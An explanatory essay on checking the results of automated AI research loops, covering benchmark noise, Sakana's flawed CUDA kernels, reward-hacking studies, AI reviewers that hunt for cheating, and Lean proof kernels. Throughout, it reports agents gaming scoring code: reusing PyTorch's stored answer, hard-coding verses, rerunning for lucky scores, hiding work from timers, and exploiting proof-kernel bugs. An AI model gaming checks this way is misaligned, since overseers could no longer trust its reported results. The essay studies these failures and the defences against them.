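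Some agents exploited the winner's curse on purpose. A monitoring model found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Noise can also hide damage. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, math or following instructions. The instruction-following test had 200 prompts, too few to detect a drop of less than about 11 points. Scores on it fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet every method passed. If rises and falls had been equally likely, the chance of all ten scores falling would have been about 1 in 1,000, so at least some of the damage was probably real.

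Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, nearly as much as the released model's 72%. In this experiment the agent optimized the Petri score itself, and 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts, so this result needs a separate test more than the others do.

The experiment with Quran recitations tested the same task first when the score was easy to exploit and then when it was much harder. In the first version, Askarbekuly and colleagues scored two coding agents on the recordings the agents were working with, and the error report printed the correct verses. The score combined three kinds of error, so lower was better. OpenAI's Codex averaged 0.007 and Anthropic's Claude Code 0.078, an apparent elevenfold lead for Codex. But Codex's programs had 19 to 41 verse numbers written directly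 into the code, many of them memorized answers, while Claude Code's had none.

In the second version, the researchers held out 107 of the 258 recordings, told the agents this, removed the correct verses from the error report and isolated each run from the others. Codex stopped memorizing verses. The researchers had expected its work to transfer badly, but on the held-out recordings its combined error in finding and separating verses was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude. Codex did have the better method, but its error was about 30% lower than Claude's rather than 90% lower. Because the researchers made all four changes at once and ran each agent only three times, the experiment can't show which change stopped the memorizing.

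The best program now runs in the recitation app. Its error on the held-out recordings was 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built software it replaced. Most of that difference comes from a single recording. The held-out set had only two recordings that were not recitations, and the old software's failure to reject one of them added 0.5 to its error. Without that 0.5, the new program's error is about a third of the old one's. The researchers also used the held-out errors to choose which program to deploy, so 0.079 is probably a little too low. But choosing among a few programs could hardly explain a threefold difference.

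## What happens when the scoring code is flawed?

A flaw in the scoring code can give a worthless candidate a higher score than any valid one. A loop that tries many candidates is likely to find such a flaw, even if nobody told the agent to look for one. Suppose 1% of candidates happen to exploit a bug that makes them look extremely fast. If the loop tests 100 candidates and keeps the fastest, the chance that at least one exploits the bug is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Such a candidate will almost certainly win, so most runs will select a faulty one. A larger test reduces the effect of luck on the scores, but it does not remove the false advantage from the bug.

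### The AI CUDA Engineer

On February 20, 2025, the Tokyo startup Sakana AI announced a system that wrote *GPU kernels*, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor, such as multiplying two matrices. (These are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to train and run, but few engineers can write them well.

The system in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) started from operations in KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks. The operations were written in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. Language models translated each one into CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its processors, and then proposed faster versions, four at a time. The harness ran each version, compared its output with PyTorch's and timed it. Versions that passed served as examples for the next round.

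In *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Halfacree (2025) reported Sakana's claim that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch. Sakana AI's launch page gave even higher figures for single operations, including a 147-fold speedup for multiplying lower triangular matrices, but the median speedup across all 250 tasks was 1.34-fold. Some news reports described the claim as up to 100-fold faster training, which would not follow even if every figure were right. If an operation takes 5% of training time, making it 147 times as fast shortens the whole run by only about 5%.

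According to Halfacree, Sakana had already thrown out some early results after discovering that the system reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run.

Users of the social network X soon reran the kernels, and one found that a kernel with a claimed speedup of about 150-fold was three times slower than PyTorch. *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* quotes Lucas Beyer of OpenAI, who found a subtle bug in the code and pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice "with wildly different results".

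Sakana admitted that the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common form of this problem, which is probably what happened here. The harness first computes the right answer with PyTorch. A kernel that does no work then returns memory that still holds this answer. Its output matches perfectly, and its measured runtime is almost zero.

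The company published its postmortem on February 21, a day after the announcement. It apologized, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the true gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme.

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in which they ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded tasks with flaws.

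Nvidia researchers Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) later re-examined the original kernels in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. They had an AI reviewer check the fastest kernels for 59 tasks in Sakana's public archive and reject any that gamed the benchmark. The 52 kernels that passed had an average speedup of 1.13 (a geometric mean, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out). The researchers used Sakana's own timings, so this figure is not an independent measurement.

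### Correct kernels with misleading speedups

A correct kernel can also get a misleading score. The revised Sakana paper includes a kernel that multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix 51 times as fast as PyTorch. A diagonal matrix has zeros off its diagonal, so each number in the output takes only one multiplication, but the PyTorch code in KernelBench did a full matrix multiplication. Rewriting that one line of PyTorch would have produced much of the same speedup.

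Another kernel ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch on a task whose answer doesn't depend on most of the calculation. The task reduces its data to single numbers and then applies softmax to each. Softmax turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1, so a list of one number always gives 1. The kernel filled in the 1, which is correct for every input.

Lange and colleagues excluded more than 80 of the 200 tasks for problems like these. They dropped tasks whose outputs were close to zero or barely changed with the input, and used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look for inefficient PyTorch code. Most exclusions were for inefficient code, so they depended largely on one model's judgment.

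METR had filtered out 43 KernelBench tasks. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, removed fewer when it made its own revision. The lab repaired tasks wherever it could and kept some of the redundant operations that METR had flagged, because real software contains them too. It also found dozens of tasks that finished within microseconds, so the time needed to start a kernel could far exceed the time needed to run it. The lab enlarged these tasks, in one case increasing the running time from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

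### How common is this?

Hari and colleagues measured how much gaming can inflate a result. They had three OpenAI models write kernels for the same 59 tasks, with up to 40 attempts at each. In the worst case, GPT-5.2's average speedup fell from 5.34 to 2.85 when they removed suspect kernels. After one attempt exploited a loophole, later attempts on the same task tended to reuse it.

Part of the inflation in Hari and colleagues' experiment came from kernels that gave correct answers. Many attempts combined existing PyTorch functions instead of using new code. Someone who only wanted a faster program would have been happy with these, but Hari and colleagues excluded them because they were studying the ability to write kernels. Whether counting such attempts inflates a score therefore depends on what its user wants to know.

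The problem extends beyond kernels. On GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries, an AI judge found that some 2025 models gamed up to 30% of tasks in ways that passed the correctness tests. The benchmark's main score counts only solutions that achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Few of the tricks met that threshold, and they made up between 1% and 5% of results under that rule.

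*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the ICLR machine-learning conference, compares scores that agents could see with scores on hidden tasks. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimizations raised the visible score but not the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, 46.8% did. The paper counts all of them as reward hacking, but some may have been genuine attempts at improvement that raised the visible score by chance or worked only on the visible tasks.

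The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps of optimization to 57.8% after 100. If every step on every task had carried the same risk, it would have reached about 95% after 100 steps, so some tasks were probably much harder to game than others. Asking agents to criticize their own work reduced the problem by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench experiments, but had no consistent effect on ALE-Bench and sometimes made it worse.

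Telling agents not to cheat has had mixed results. When Hari and colleagues added such instructions for GPT-5-mini, attempts that only called PyTorch functions fell from 536 to 95, but attempts that gamed the benchmark rose from 97 to 126. *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), found that GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5.2 rarely cheated when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The newer models may follow such instructions better, but the tasks were also different.

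Flawed scoring code can also reject good work. Anthropic notes that models often can't reach 100% on a benchmark because some of its questions are ambiguous or impossible to answer. In a research loop, these errors would make the agent discard sound ideas, and nobody would notice unless they checked the rejected ideas.

### What would each check have caught?

The Sakana kernels are a useful test for defenses because their numbers were wrong for different reasons. Judging from the published descriptions, the main checks would have performed roughly as follows:

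| Check | Kernel that returned PyTorch's answer | Diagonal matrix with a slow baseline | Answer that is always 1 | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical speed limit | Yes, on large operations | No | Probably | Minutes of arithmetic per task |
| Fresh inputs | No | No | No | A few more runs per kernel |
| Running twice and comparing outputs | Often | No | No | One more run per kernel |
| Running the kernel in isolation | Yes | No | No | Some engineering, slower tests |
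| Second harness | Yes | Only with a better baseline | Only with a better task | Hours or days of work, once |
| Reading the task and its baseline | No | Yes | Yes | Up to an hour per task |

**Physical speed limits.** A processor can do only so many calculations per second and move only so much data, so every operation has a minimum time:

minimum time = max(calculations / peak calculation rate, bytes moved / peak memory speed).

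Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 processor. This takes about 137 billion calculations. The H100 can do at most 990 trillion per second at the precision used in the example, so the calculations take at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen during the calculations, so the minimum total is still 0.138 milliseconds. Any kernel with a lower time hasn't done the full multiplication. If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds, a kernel that does the full multiplication can be at most about 1.45 times as fast.

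The same reasoning makes Sakana's 147-fold speedup look suspicious before anyone runs the code. Multiplying two lower triangular matrices takes about a sixth of the calculations of a full multiplication, so skipping the zeros could make a kernel at most about six times as fast as an efficient full multiplication at the same precision.

Less extreme cheating doesn't break the physical speed limit. Hari and colleagues checked for kernels that ran more than 10% faster than is physically possible, and seldom found any. A kernel that skips one step out of five gains an unfair advantage while staying within that limit.

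If the harness uses new data for each test, a kernel can't pass by storing the answers to old data. The revised Sakana harness varies the starting values and input size, and KernelBench can now draw numbers from several random distributions. But new data would not have exposed the kernel that returned PyTorch's answer, because PyTorch computes the right answer for that data too.

Random test data can also miss rare cases. In one GSO task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to write code that recognizes when a list of row numbers is consecutive. Its code checks only the first, middle and last numbers, so it wrongly accepts the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4. Randomly generated lists almost never have this pattern, so the tests didn't catch the mistake. To find it, a person or another model has to read the code and design an input that breaks it.

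In a determinism check, the harness runs a kernel twice on the same input and requires identical outputs. Wafer, a company that optimizes AI software, used this check to catch a kernel that read past the end of its assigned memory. The kernel's output varied because the data it read there changed from run to run. An exact comparison can also reject correct kernels, since some add numbers in a different order each time and get slightly different rounding errors.

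Freezing the scoring file, as Karpathy did, would not have helped Sakana, because a kernel can read memory it shares with the harness without editing any file. It is safer to run the kernel in a separate process and compute the correct answer only after the kernel has finished. The timer should also be outside the kernel's control, since Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab found kernels that did their work where the timer could not measure it.

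Isolation doesn't stop an agent from exploiting how the score is defined. Li and colleagues cite METR's tests on a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Some agents froze parts of the model or stopped training as soon as the model reached the target. METR needed the contest's maintainer to distinguish these brittle gains from real improvements.

Researchers can check a harness against a second, independently written one, as the X user who reran Sakana's kernel in effect did. The second harness is unlikely to have the same memory bug, so a large disagreement between the two shows that at least one is wrong. If both use the same tasks and PyTorch code, however, both will produce the 51-fold speedup for diagonal matrices.

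Most of these checks are cheap enough to run on every kernel, and a company can save the expensive ones for results it plans to use or announce. Lange and colleagues estimate that optimizing a kernel costs about $5 in model fees and takes less than two hours on four processors. Paying a person $150 an hour to inspect every kernel would cost many times more than producing them. Spending an hour on each of the ten fastest kernels, which are the most likely to have exploited a flaw, would cost $1,500. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab strongly recommends inspecting high-scoring outputs even after all the automated checks.

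An AI reviewer could do some of this inspection. Lange and colleagues built three AI checkers, each for one type of error. The checker for code that would not compile was 82% accurate, the one for memory errors was 80% accurate, and the one for wrong numerical results was 73% accurate. These figures are rough because they tuned each checker on only 30 kernels, half of them sound. The models also date from 2025.

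Li and colleagues tested newer models on HackBench, a set of 169 records of AI research runs that contain cheating. A typical record has 264 commands, and the model has to find the one that is part of the cheating. The F1 score combines the share of flagged commands that were cheating with the share of cheating commands that the model flagged. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 65 out of 100.

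This test is harder than deciding whether to trust a result, since a reviewer could suspect a run without finding the exact command. But every record in HackBench contains cheating, so the score doesn't show how often a reviewer would reject an honest run. In 128 of the records, another model inserted the cheating, which may be easier or harder to find than natural cheating.

### What does a 52-fold speedup show?

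Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

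Anthropic acknowledges that the test does not show Claude can make the company's real training runs 52 times as fast, because the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves. Engineers have presumably already removed most of the waste from the code for large training runs.

The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. If the checks are sound, Mythos Preview's program ran about 17 times as fast as Opus 4's and 13 times as fast as the person's. The person might have made their program faster with more time, so their result doesn't show the best a human could do.

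A fixed harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, though, because stronger models may be better at finding its flaws. In the Nvidia experiment, GPT-5.2 often returned hard-coded answers that passed the tests, while the weaker models rarely did. A loophole that Opus 4 missed could inflate only the Mythos Preview score. Anthropic describes the correctness checks but no separate inspection of the winning programs. That is a reason to inspect the fastest ones, though it isn't evidence that the 52-fold figure is wrong.

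### Can agents build the harness?

If people have to write and inspect every harness, they are still part of the loop, even if they review none of its results. Li and colleagues tested whether an agent could take over this work. In their AutoBenchmark experiment, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 created benchmarks for AI research agents, including the tasks, reference solutions and grading criteria. It had ten rounds to improve each benchmark.

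The aim was a benchmark that was both valid and difficult. An agent could make a benchmark difficult simply by making it impossible, so the harness first checked that the agent's own reference solution scored at least 90%. AI judges then reviewed the benchmark for problems such as incorrect grading and infeasible tasks. Finally, Claude Opus 5, which had played no part in the process, attempted the best version of each benchmark:

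| Subject of the benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Judging authors' replies to reviewers | One sentence | 83.1 |
| Judging authors' replies to reviewers | Detailed | 65.9 |
| Avoiding dead-end research ideas | One sentence | 90.7 |
| Avoiding dead-end research ideas | Detailed | 84.4 |

The unaided agent's benchmark was too easy to tell strong models apart. But the drop from 98 to 66 probably overstates the value of human direction, because there was only one unaided run, each benchmark had ten tasks, and the agent had chosen a different subject. It is fairer to compare one sentence of direction with detailed direction on the same subject, where the differences are 17 and 6 points. The detailed direction also came with a hand-picked collection of source material, so it's unclear how much the instructions themselves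 helped.

A faulty harness can still produce a low score. The AI judges found faults that the scores could not reveal, such as supposedly neutral files that gave away the answers. In the unaided run, Muse Spark scored 100 on each of the first three versions, although one failed all five of the judges' criteria and another failed two. The judges were the same model as the benchmark's creator, so it is more likely that some faults escaped both.

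In another experiment, Li and colleagues split a run in two after five rounds, when the agent had stopped making progress on building a benchmark about finding bugs in training code. One copy continued alone. The other received three instructions from a person, one of which was to grade a repair by how the program behaved instead of using a fixed checker. Muse Spark scored 88 on the unaided copy's benchmark and 64 on the other. The instructions changed only how the benchmark tested its subject, including how it scored answers. Li and colleagues expect agents to need less of this help as models improve.

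Agents may already be more useful for repairing a harness than for designing one. One agent can look for ways to cheat while another fixes each flaw the first one finds. On KernelBench, this process has reduced the success rate of attacks by a stronger model to zero, including attacks that used known exploits. The process would not fix the slow baseline for diagonal matrices, though, because a kernel that beats a slow baseline isn't cheating.

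## Can a small trusted checker replace a human reader?

A small program can check a mathematical proof more reliably than a person can, as long as the proof is in a formal language that spells out every step. Nobody then has to read the proof to know that it is valid, but a person still has to read the theorem to confirm that the formal statement expresses what its author meant, which the program can't check. Most claims in AI research are not theorems, so this kind of check covers only part of what a research loop produces.

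### From a statement to an accepted proof

Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is mechanical if no step is missing. The *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, therefore requires a system to output proofs that a small, simple, independent program can check. The part that searches for proofs can then be large, complicated and unreliable, because its mistakes lead only to proofs that the checker rejects.

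The startup Axiom built AxiomProver this way, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). An AI model translates a problem into Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, and searches for a proof. A separate checker then verifies every step.

Lean's own checker is its *trusted kernel*. The Wikipedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* includes a theorem that is small enough to follow by hand. With the letters changed, its statement is

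a ∧ b → b ∧ a

In words, if a and b are both true, then b and a are both true. Lean treats a statement as a type of object, and a proof as an object of that type, called a *proof term*. Here the proof term is a function that turns any proof of "a and b" into a proof of "b and a":

fun ⟨ha, hb⟩ => ⟨hb, ha⟩

The function splits the proof it receives into ha, which proves a, and hb, which proves b, and returns them in the opposite order. The kernel then checks that the first part of the returned pair proves b and the second proves a, as a proof of "b and a" requires. Both do, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had forgotten to swap them, the kernel would find a proof of a where a proof of b belongs and reject the theorem.

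Authors rarely write proof terms by hand. For example, they can give the single command "grind", and Lean will search for a proof of this theorem. But every method of finding a proof must produce a proof term, and the kernel checks that term the same way whether it came from a person, a search program or a language model.

An audit sample can only estimate how often a system is wrong, but the kernel checks every proof, so the error rate of the system that wrote the proofs is almost irrelevant. A model that fails 99 times out of 100 is still useful if the kernel rejects the 99 failures.

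### What must people still trust?

Anyone who relies on a proof without reading it has to trust the kernel, the computer that runs it, and the *axioms*, which are the statements the proof assumes. Most Lean proofs use only three standard axioms. A placeholder called "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that leaving one in a minor result lets every result that depends on it pass. Lean can list everything a theorem assumes, so a quick automated check finds these gaps.

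Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows why this list matters. The security company found that Lean's compiled code disagreed with its logical definitions about a small operation on text. For a request for one byte at a very distant position, the definition returned nothing, while the compiled code returned the entire text. A command called native_decide lets a proof rely on compiled code. The company used both answers to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. The kernel had no bug, and the list of axioms included an extra one showing that the proof relied on compiled code.

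Somebody also has to run the check, which can be difficult for very large proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in more than 13 million lines of Lean. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to check it in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena Project blog. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

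Finally, people have to trust that the formal statement expresses the theorem the author claims. This property is called *statement fidelity*, and the kernel can't check it.

### What did Lean check in 2026?

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. A mathematician at Cornell told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

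About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, according to Xena, but the three withdrawn papers did not, and none of them had been formally checked. The withdrawals therefore don't count against proof checkers. They are only weak evidence in favor of checkers, because all three papers shared a single error, and a paper picked at random would have had about a 55% chance of having no Lean code. The better reason to trust the checked papers is that a kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign.

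A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Of 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code checked the proof of the conjecture, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have thought it did.

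OpenAI's December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture shows the same distinction. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Lean accepted a proof of one. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers claim more, including that there are infinitely many counterexamples. The Lean proof doesn't establish those broader claims.

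The clearest case of a checker replacing human readers is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released the proof on November 20 as 17.4 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note that did not contain the argument. Reading the code at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it themselves, several separately developed checkers had accepted the proof, and two organizations that maintain Lean and its main library had certified it. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around the argument.

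### What if the kernel is wrong?

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the Lean disproof, produced with AI help, on July 25. An independent checker called nanoda also accepted it, according to a report on the Openwall security mailing list (Openwall, 2026).

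Three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a bug in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a post by skybrian, gives the Lean developers' account of the bug at length. A Lean proof can define new types of object, and these definitions can have parameters. If a certain kind of definition never used one of its parameters, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it, so a proof could hide an invalid expression there. Nanoda did check the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug in how it handled expressions that extract one part of an object, and this bug let through the expression hidden in the Collatz proof.

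The developers pushed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report. Nanoda's bug had been public and fixed for a week, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

An honest mistake would be very unlikely to trigger this bug, because Lean's normal interface catches the invalid expression. The definition had to be sent straight to the kernel. The danger comes from systems that search for anything the kernel will accept, just as coding agents find flaws in scoring code. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" and expected it to keep happening. The false Collatz result drew attention because the conjecture is famous, but a false but plausible lemma inside a long automated project might go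 unnoticed for much longer.

Other bugs appeared around the same time, including one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's developers fixed it on July 22, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Exploiting it required a malicious program running alongside the kernel. It did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, although that procedure did not stop the Collatz bug. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, people have found similar bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

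One defense is to run several kernels, so that an invalid proof has to pass all of them. This works best if different people wrote them from scratch. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied the relevant part of the official design. The Lean project later reported another kernel bug, and nanoda also accepted the invalid proof in that case, while lean4lean was probably unaffected. Checkers can have correlated errors, much as AI reviewers do, although a kernel bug is usually easier to fix once found.

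The developers also promised in Lean's release notes (2026) to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. Lean's Kernel Arena, a public test site for checkers, lists 36 entries, including some written in COBOL and Fortran, though several are variants of one another. The site tests each one on 97 invalid proofs. In the round under way in late 2026, nine entries accepted between one and six of these proofs. The other 27 accepted none, though some declined to judge certain proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97.

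Running more kernels takes little computing time. The official one takes 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the fastest entry takes about a minute. But the arena's tests cover only the kinds of bug somebody has already thought of. A stronger defense is to prove that the checker is correct. Two of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. The formal proof also depends on a checker, but an attacker would have to defeat several very different programs at once.

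Even with occasional bugs, a kernel checks whether each step of a proof follows far more reliably than a human reviewer does. Fatigue doesn't affect it, and anyone can rerun it. The remaining risk comes mainly from systems that have an incentive to exploit its bugs, so companies that use proof checkers in automated loops should keep them up to date and out of the agents' control.

### Is it the right theorem?

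A formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem is a larger problem than a kernel bug, because the mismatch can arise without anyone attacking the system. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His formal version looks right and compiles, but it allows zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, so no proof of it would compile and someone would discover the mistake. An error that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel can accept a proof of the wrong statement.

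Lean also gives values to expressions that mathematicians usually leave undefined. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent's translation of a theorem about sets of matrices in which every member's inverse is also in the set. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's library defines the inverse of such a matrix as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore met every condition in the translation, although it is not the kind of set the textbook meant.

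Zhang and colleagues measured how often Lean translations compile but are not faithful to the original statement. They had eight AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. Two AI judges from different companies then decided whether each translation that compiled was faithful. The share of statements with a translation that compiled was 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points higher than the share with one that was also judged faithful.

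An agent built on GPT-5.2 that could use tools had the widest gap, at 29.5 points. Its code compiled for 87% of the statements, but the judges accepted its translations of only 58% of them. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the rejected translations were wrong, and these account for 23.8 points of the gap. A narrow gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model translates well. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the narrowest, but the judges accepted its translations of only 27% of the statements, because most of the others didn't compile.

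The agent's most useful tool was also the main cause of its gap. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues let GPT-5.2 see Lean's error messages and revise its code:

| GPT-5.2, 227 statements | Compiled | Judged faithful | Compiled but judged unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Lean's feedback | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| With Lean's feedback | 203 | 127 | 76 |

Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but the share of compiling translations that were unfaithful also rose, from 17% to 37%. This is a case of Goodhart's law, because the agent revised its code until it compiled, and some changes that removed an error message also changed the meaning.

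Newer models do much better. Without any tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced code that compiled for 94% and 96% of the statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge, rejected 54 of their translations. But when Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections, they classified only four as translation errors and attributed most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. The known errors amount to 0.5% of Astra's compiling translations and 1.4% of Opus 5.5's.

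The true rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. Even so, serious mistranslations of textbook statements now seem rare.

As with any reviewer, a larger share of a judge's rejections are false alarms when errors are rare. If a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and accepts 10% of unfaithful ones, 79% of its rejections are correct when 30% of translations are unfaithful, but only 8% are correct when 1% are unfaithful.

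Research statements can be much harder to check than textbook ones. One recent project needed more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Lean's main library to state the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups contains more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, including about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions on which the proof relies. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked that the most difficult definitions were right.

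He argues that the best evidence for them is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The classification is a complete list of a certain kind of mathematical object, so a mistake in defining one of these objects would probably have made the list wrong and the theorem impossible to prove. This reassurance doesn't hold for every theorem, because a mistake that adds an impossible condition leaves a theorem that applies to nothing and is very easy to prove.

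The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to trust because other people had written it years before. As Fukui describes, an early version depended on the value that Lean gives the zeta function at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false. Two mathematicians showed that it is about −0.98, and the current version excludes 1. After Alpöge's release, people only had to confirm that his proof ended in this existing statement, and they used two independent tools to do so.

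This suggests putting human review before the search in an automated loop. People check the definitions and the statement once, and agents can then make any number of attempts without further approval. Fukui argues that a statement chosen by the author of its proof deserves more scrutiny than one that others fixed in advance. A goal that an agent writes for itself deserves the same extra scrutiny.

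### Are the critics right?

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have opposed this use of formal proofs since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. Their main objections are that nobody knows whether the formal definitions are right, that the checker itself needs checking, and that an unreadable proof is of no use.

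Their worry about definitions is well founded. They note that mathematicians took about a century to work out what conditions a polyhedron must meet for Euler's formula to hold, and they report that people reading the OpenAI papers spend days examining definitions before they can assess the proofs. Checking is still useful, because reading a few thousand lines of definitions, though a lot of work, is far less work than reading millions of lines of proof.

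The evidence for their second objection is weaker than they suggest. They treat OpenAI's withdrawals as a sign that the automated pipeline is fragile, but the withdrawn papers had no Lean code. They also write that nanoda missed the false Collatz proof because of blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but the developers found two unrelated bugs. Shared blind spots do exist, since a later bug got past both checkers. DeMillo and Lipton are also right that one false result in a widely used library could let people prove anything that builds on it. But the damage need not be permanent, because a computer can recheck the whole library within an hour after each fix.

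Whether an unreadable proof is useful depends on what it is for. A mathematician looking for new ideas may learn nothing from 17 million lines of code, but an engineer who needs to know that an algorithm never returns a wrong answer doesn't have to understand why. An automated loop is closer to the engineer's case, since an agent can build on a proven result without any person understanding it. People deciding where the research should go next would still benefit from understanding it.

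Verification can also come before understanding instead of replacing it. Five days after Alpöge's release, a rewritten version of the proof was about 150 times shorter, and mathematicians had begun to write guides to it. Formalization can also teach authors about their own work. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a proof about magic squares to a journal, and a reviewer suggested formalizing it in Lean. Doing so with AI agents forced Fukui to write down a claim that the 60-page manuscript had assumed without proof.

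Formal checking is also becoming practical for ordinary mathematicians. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own papers. But in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), who are among Lean's strongest supporters, warn that formalizing everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage. They favor a large, coordinated effort instead.

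### How much of AI research can a checker cover?

Besides proofs, a small program can check the output of *solvers*, programs that search for a solution to a set of constraints. AI researchers and engineers use them for tasks such as scheduling jobs on a group of processors. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check that it meets the constraints. If it reports that none exists, or that no better one exists, there is nothing to inspect unless it also supplies a *certificate*, a record of reasoning that another program can verify.

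Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example with four constraints on two true-or-false values, x and y:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

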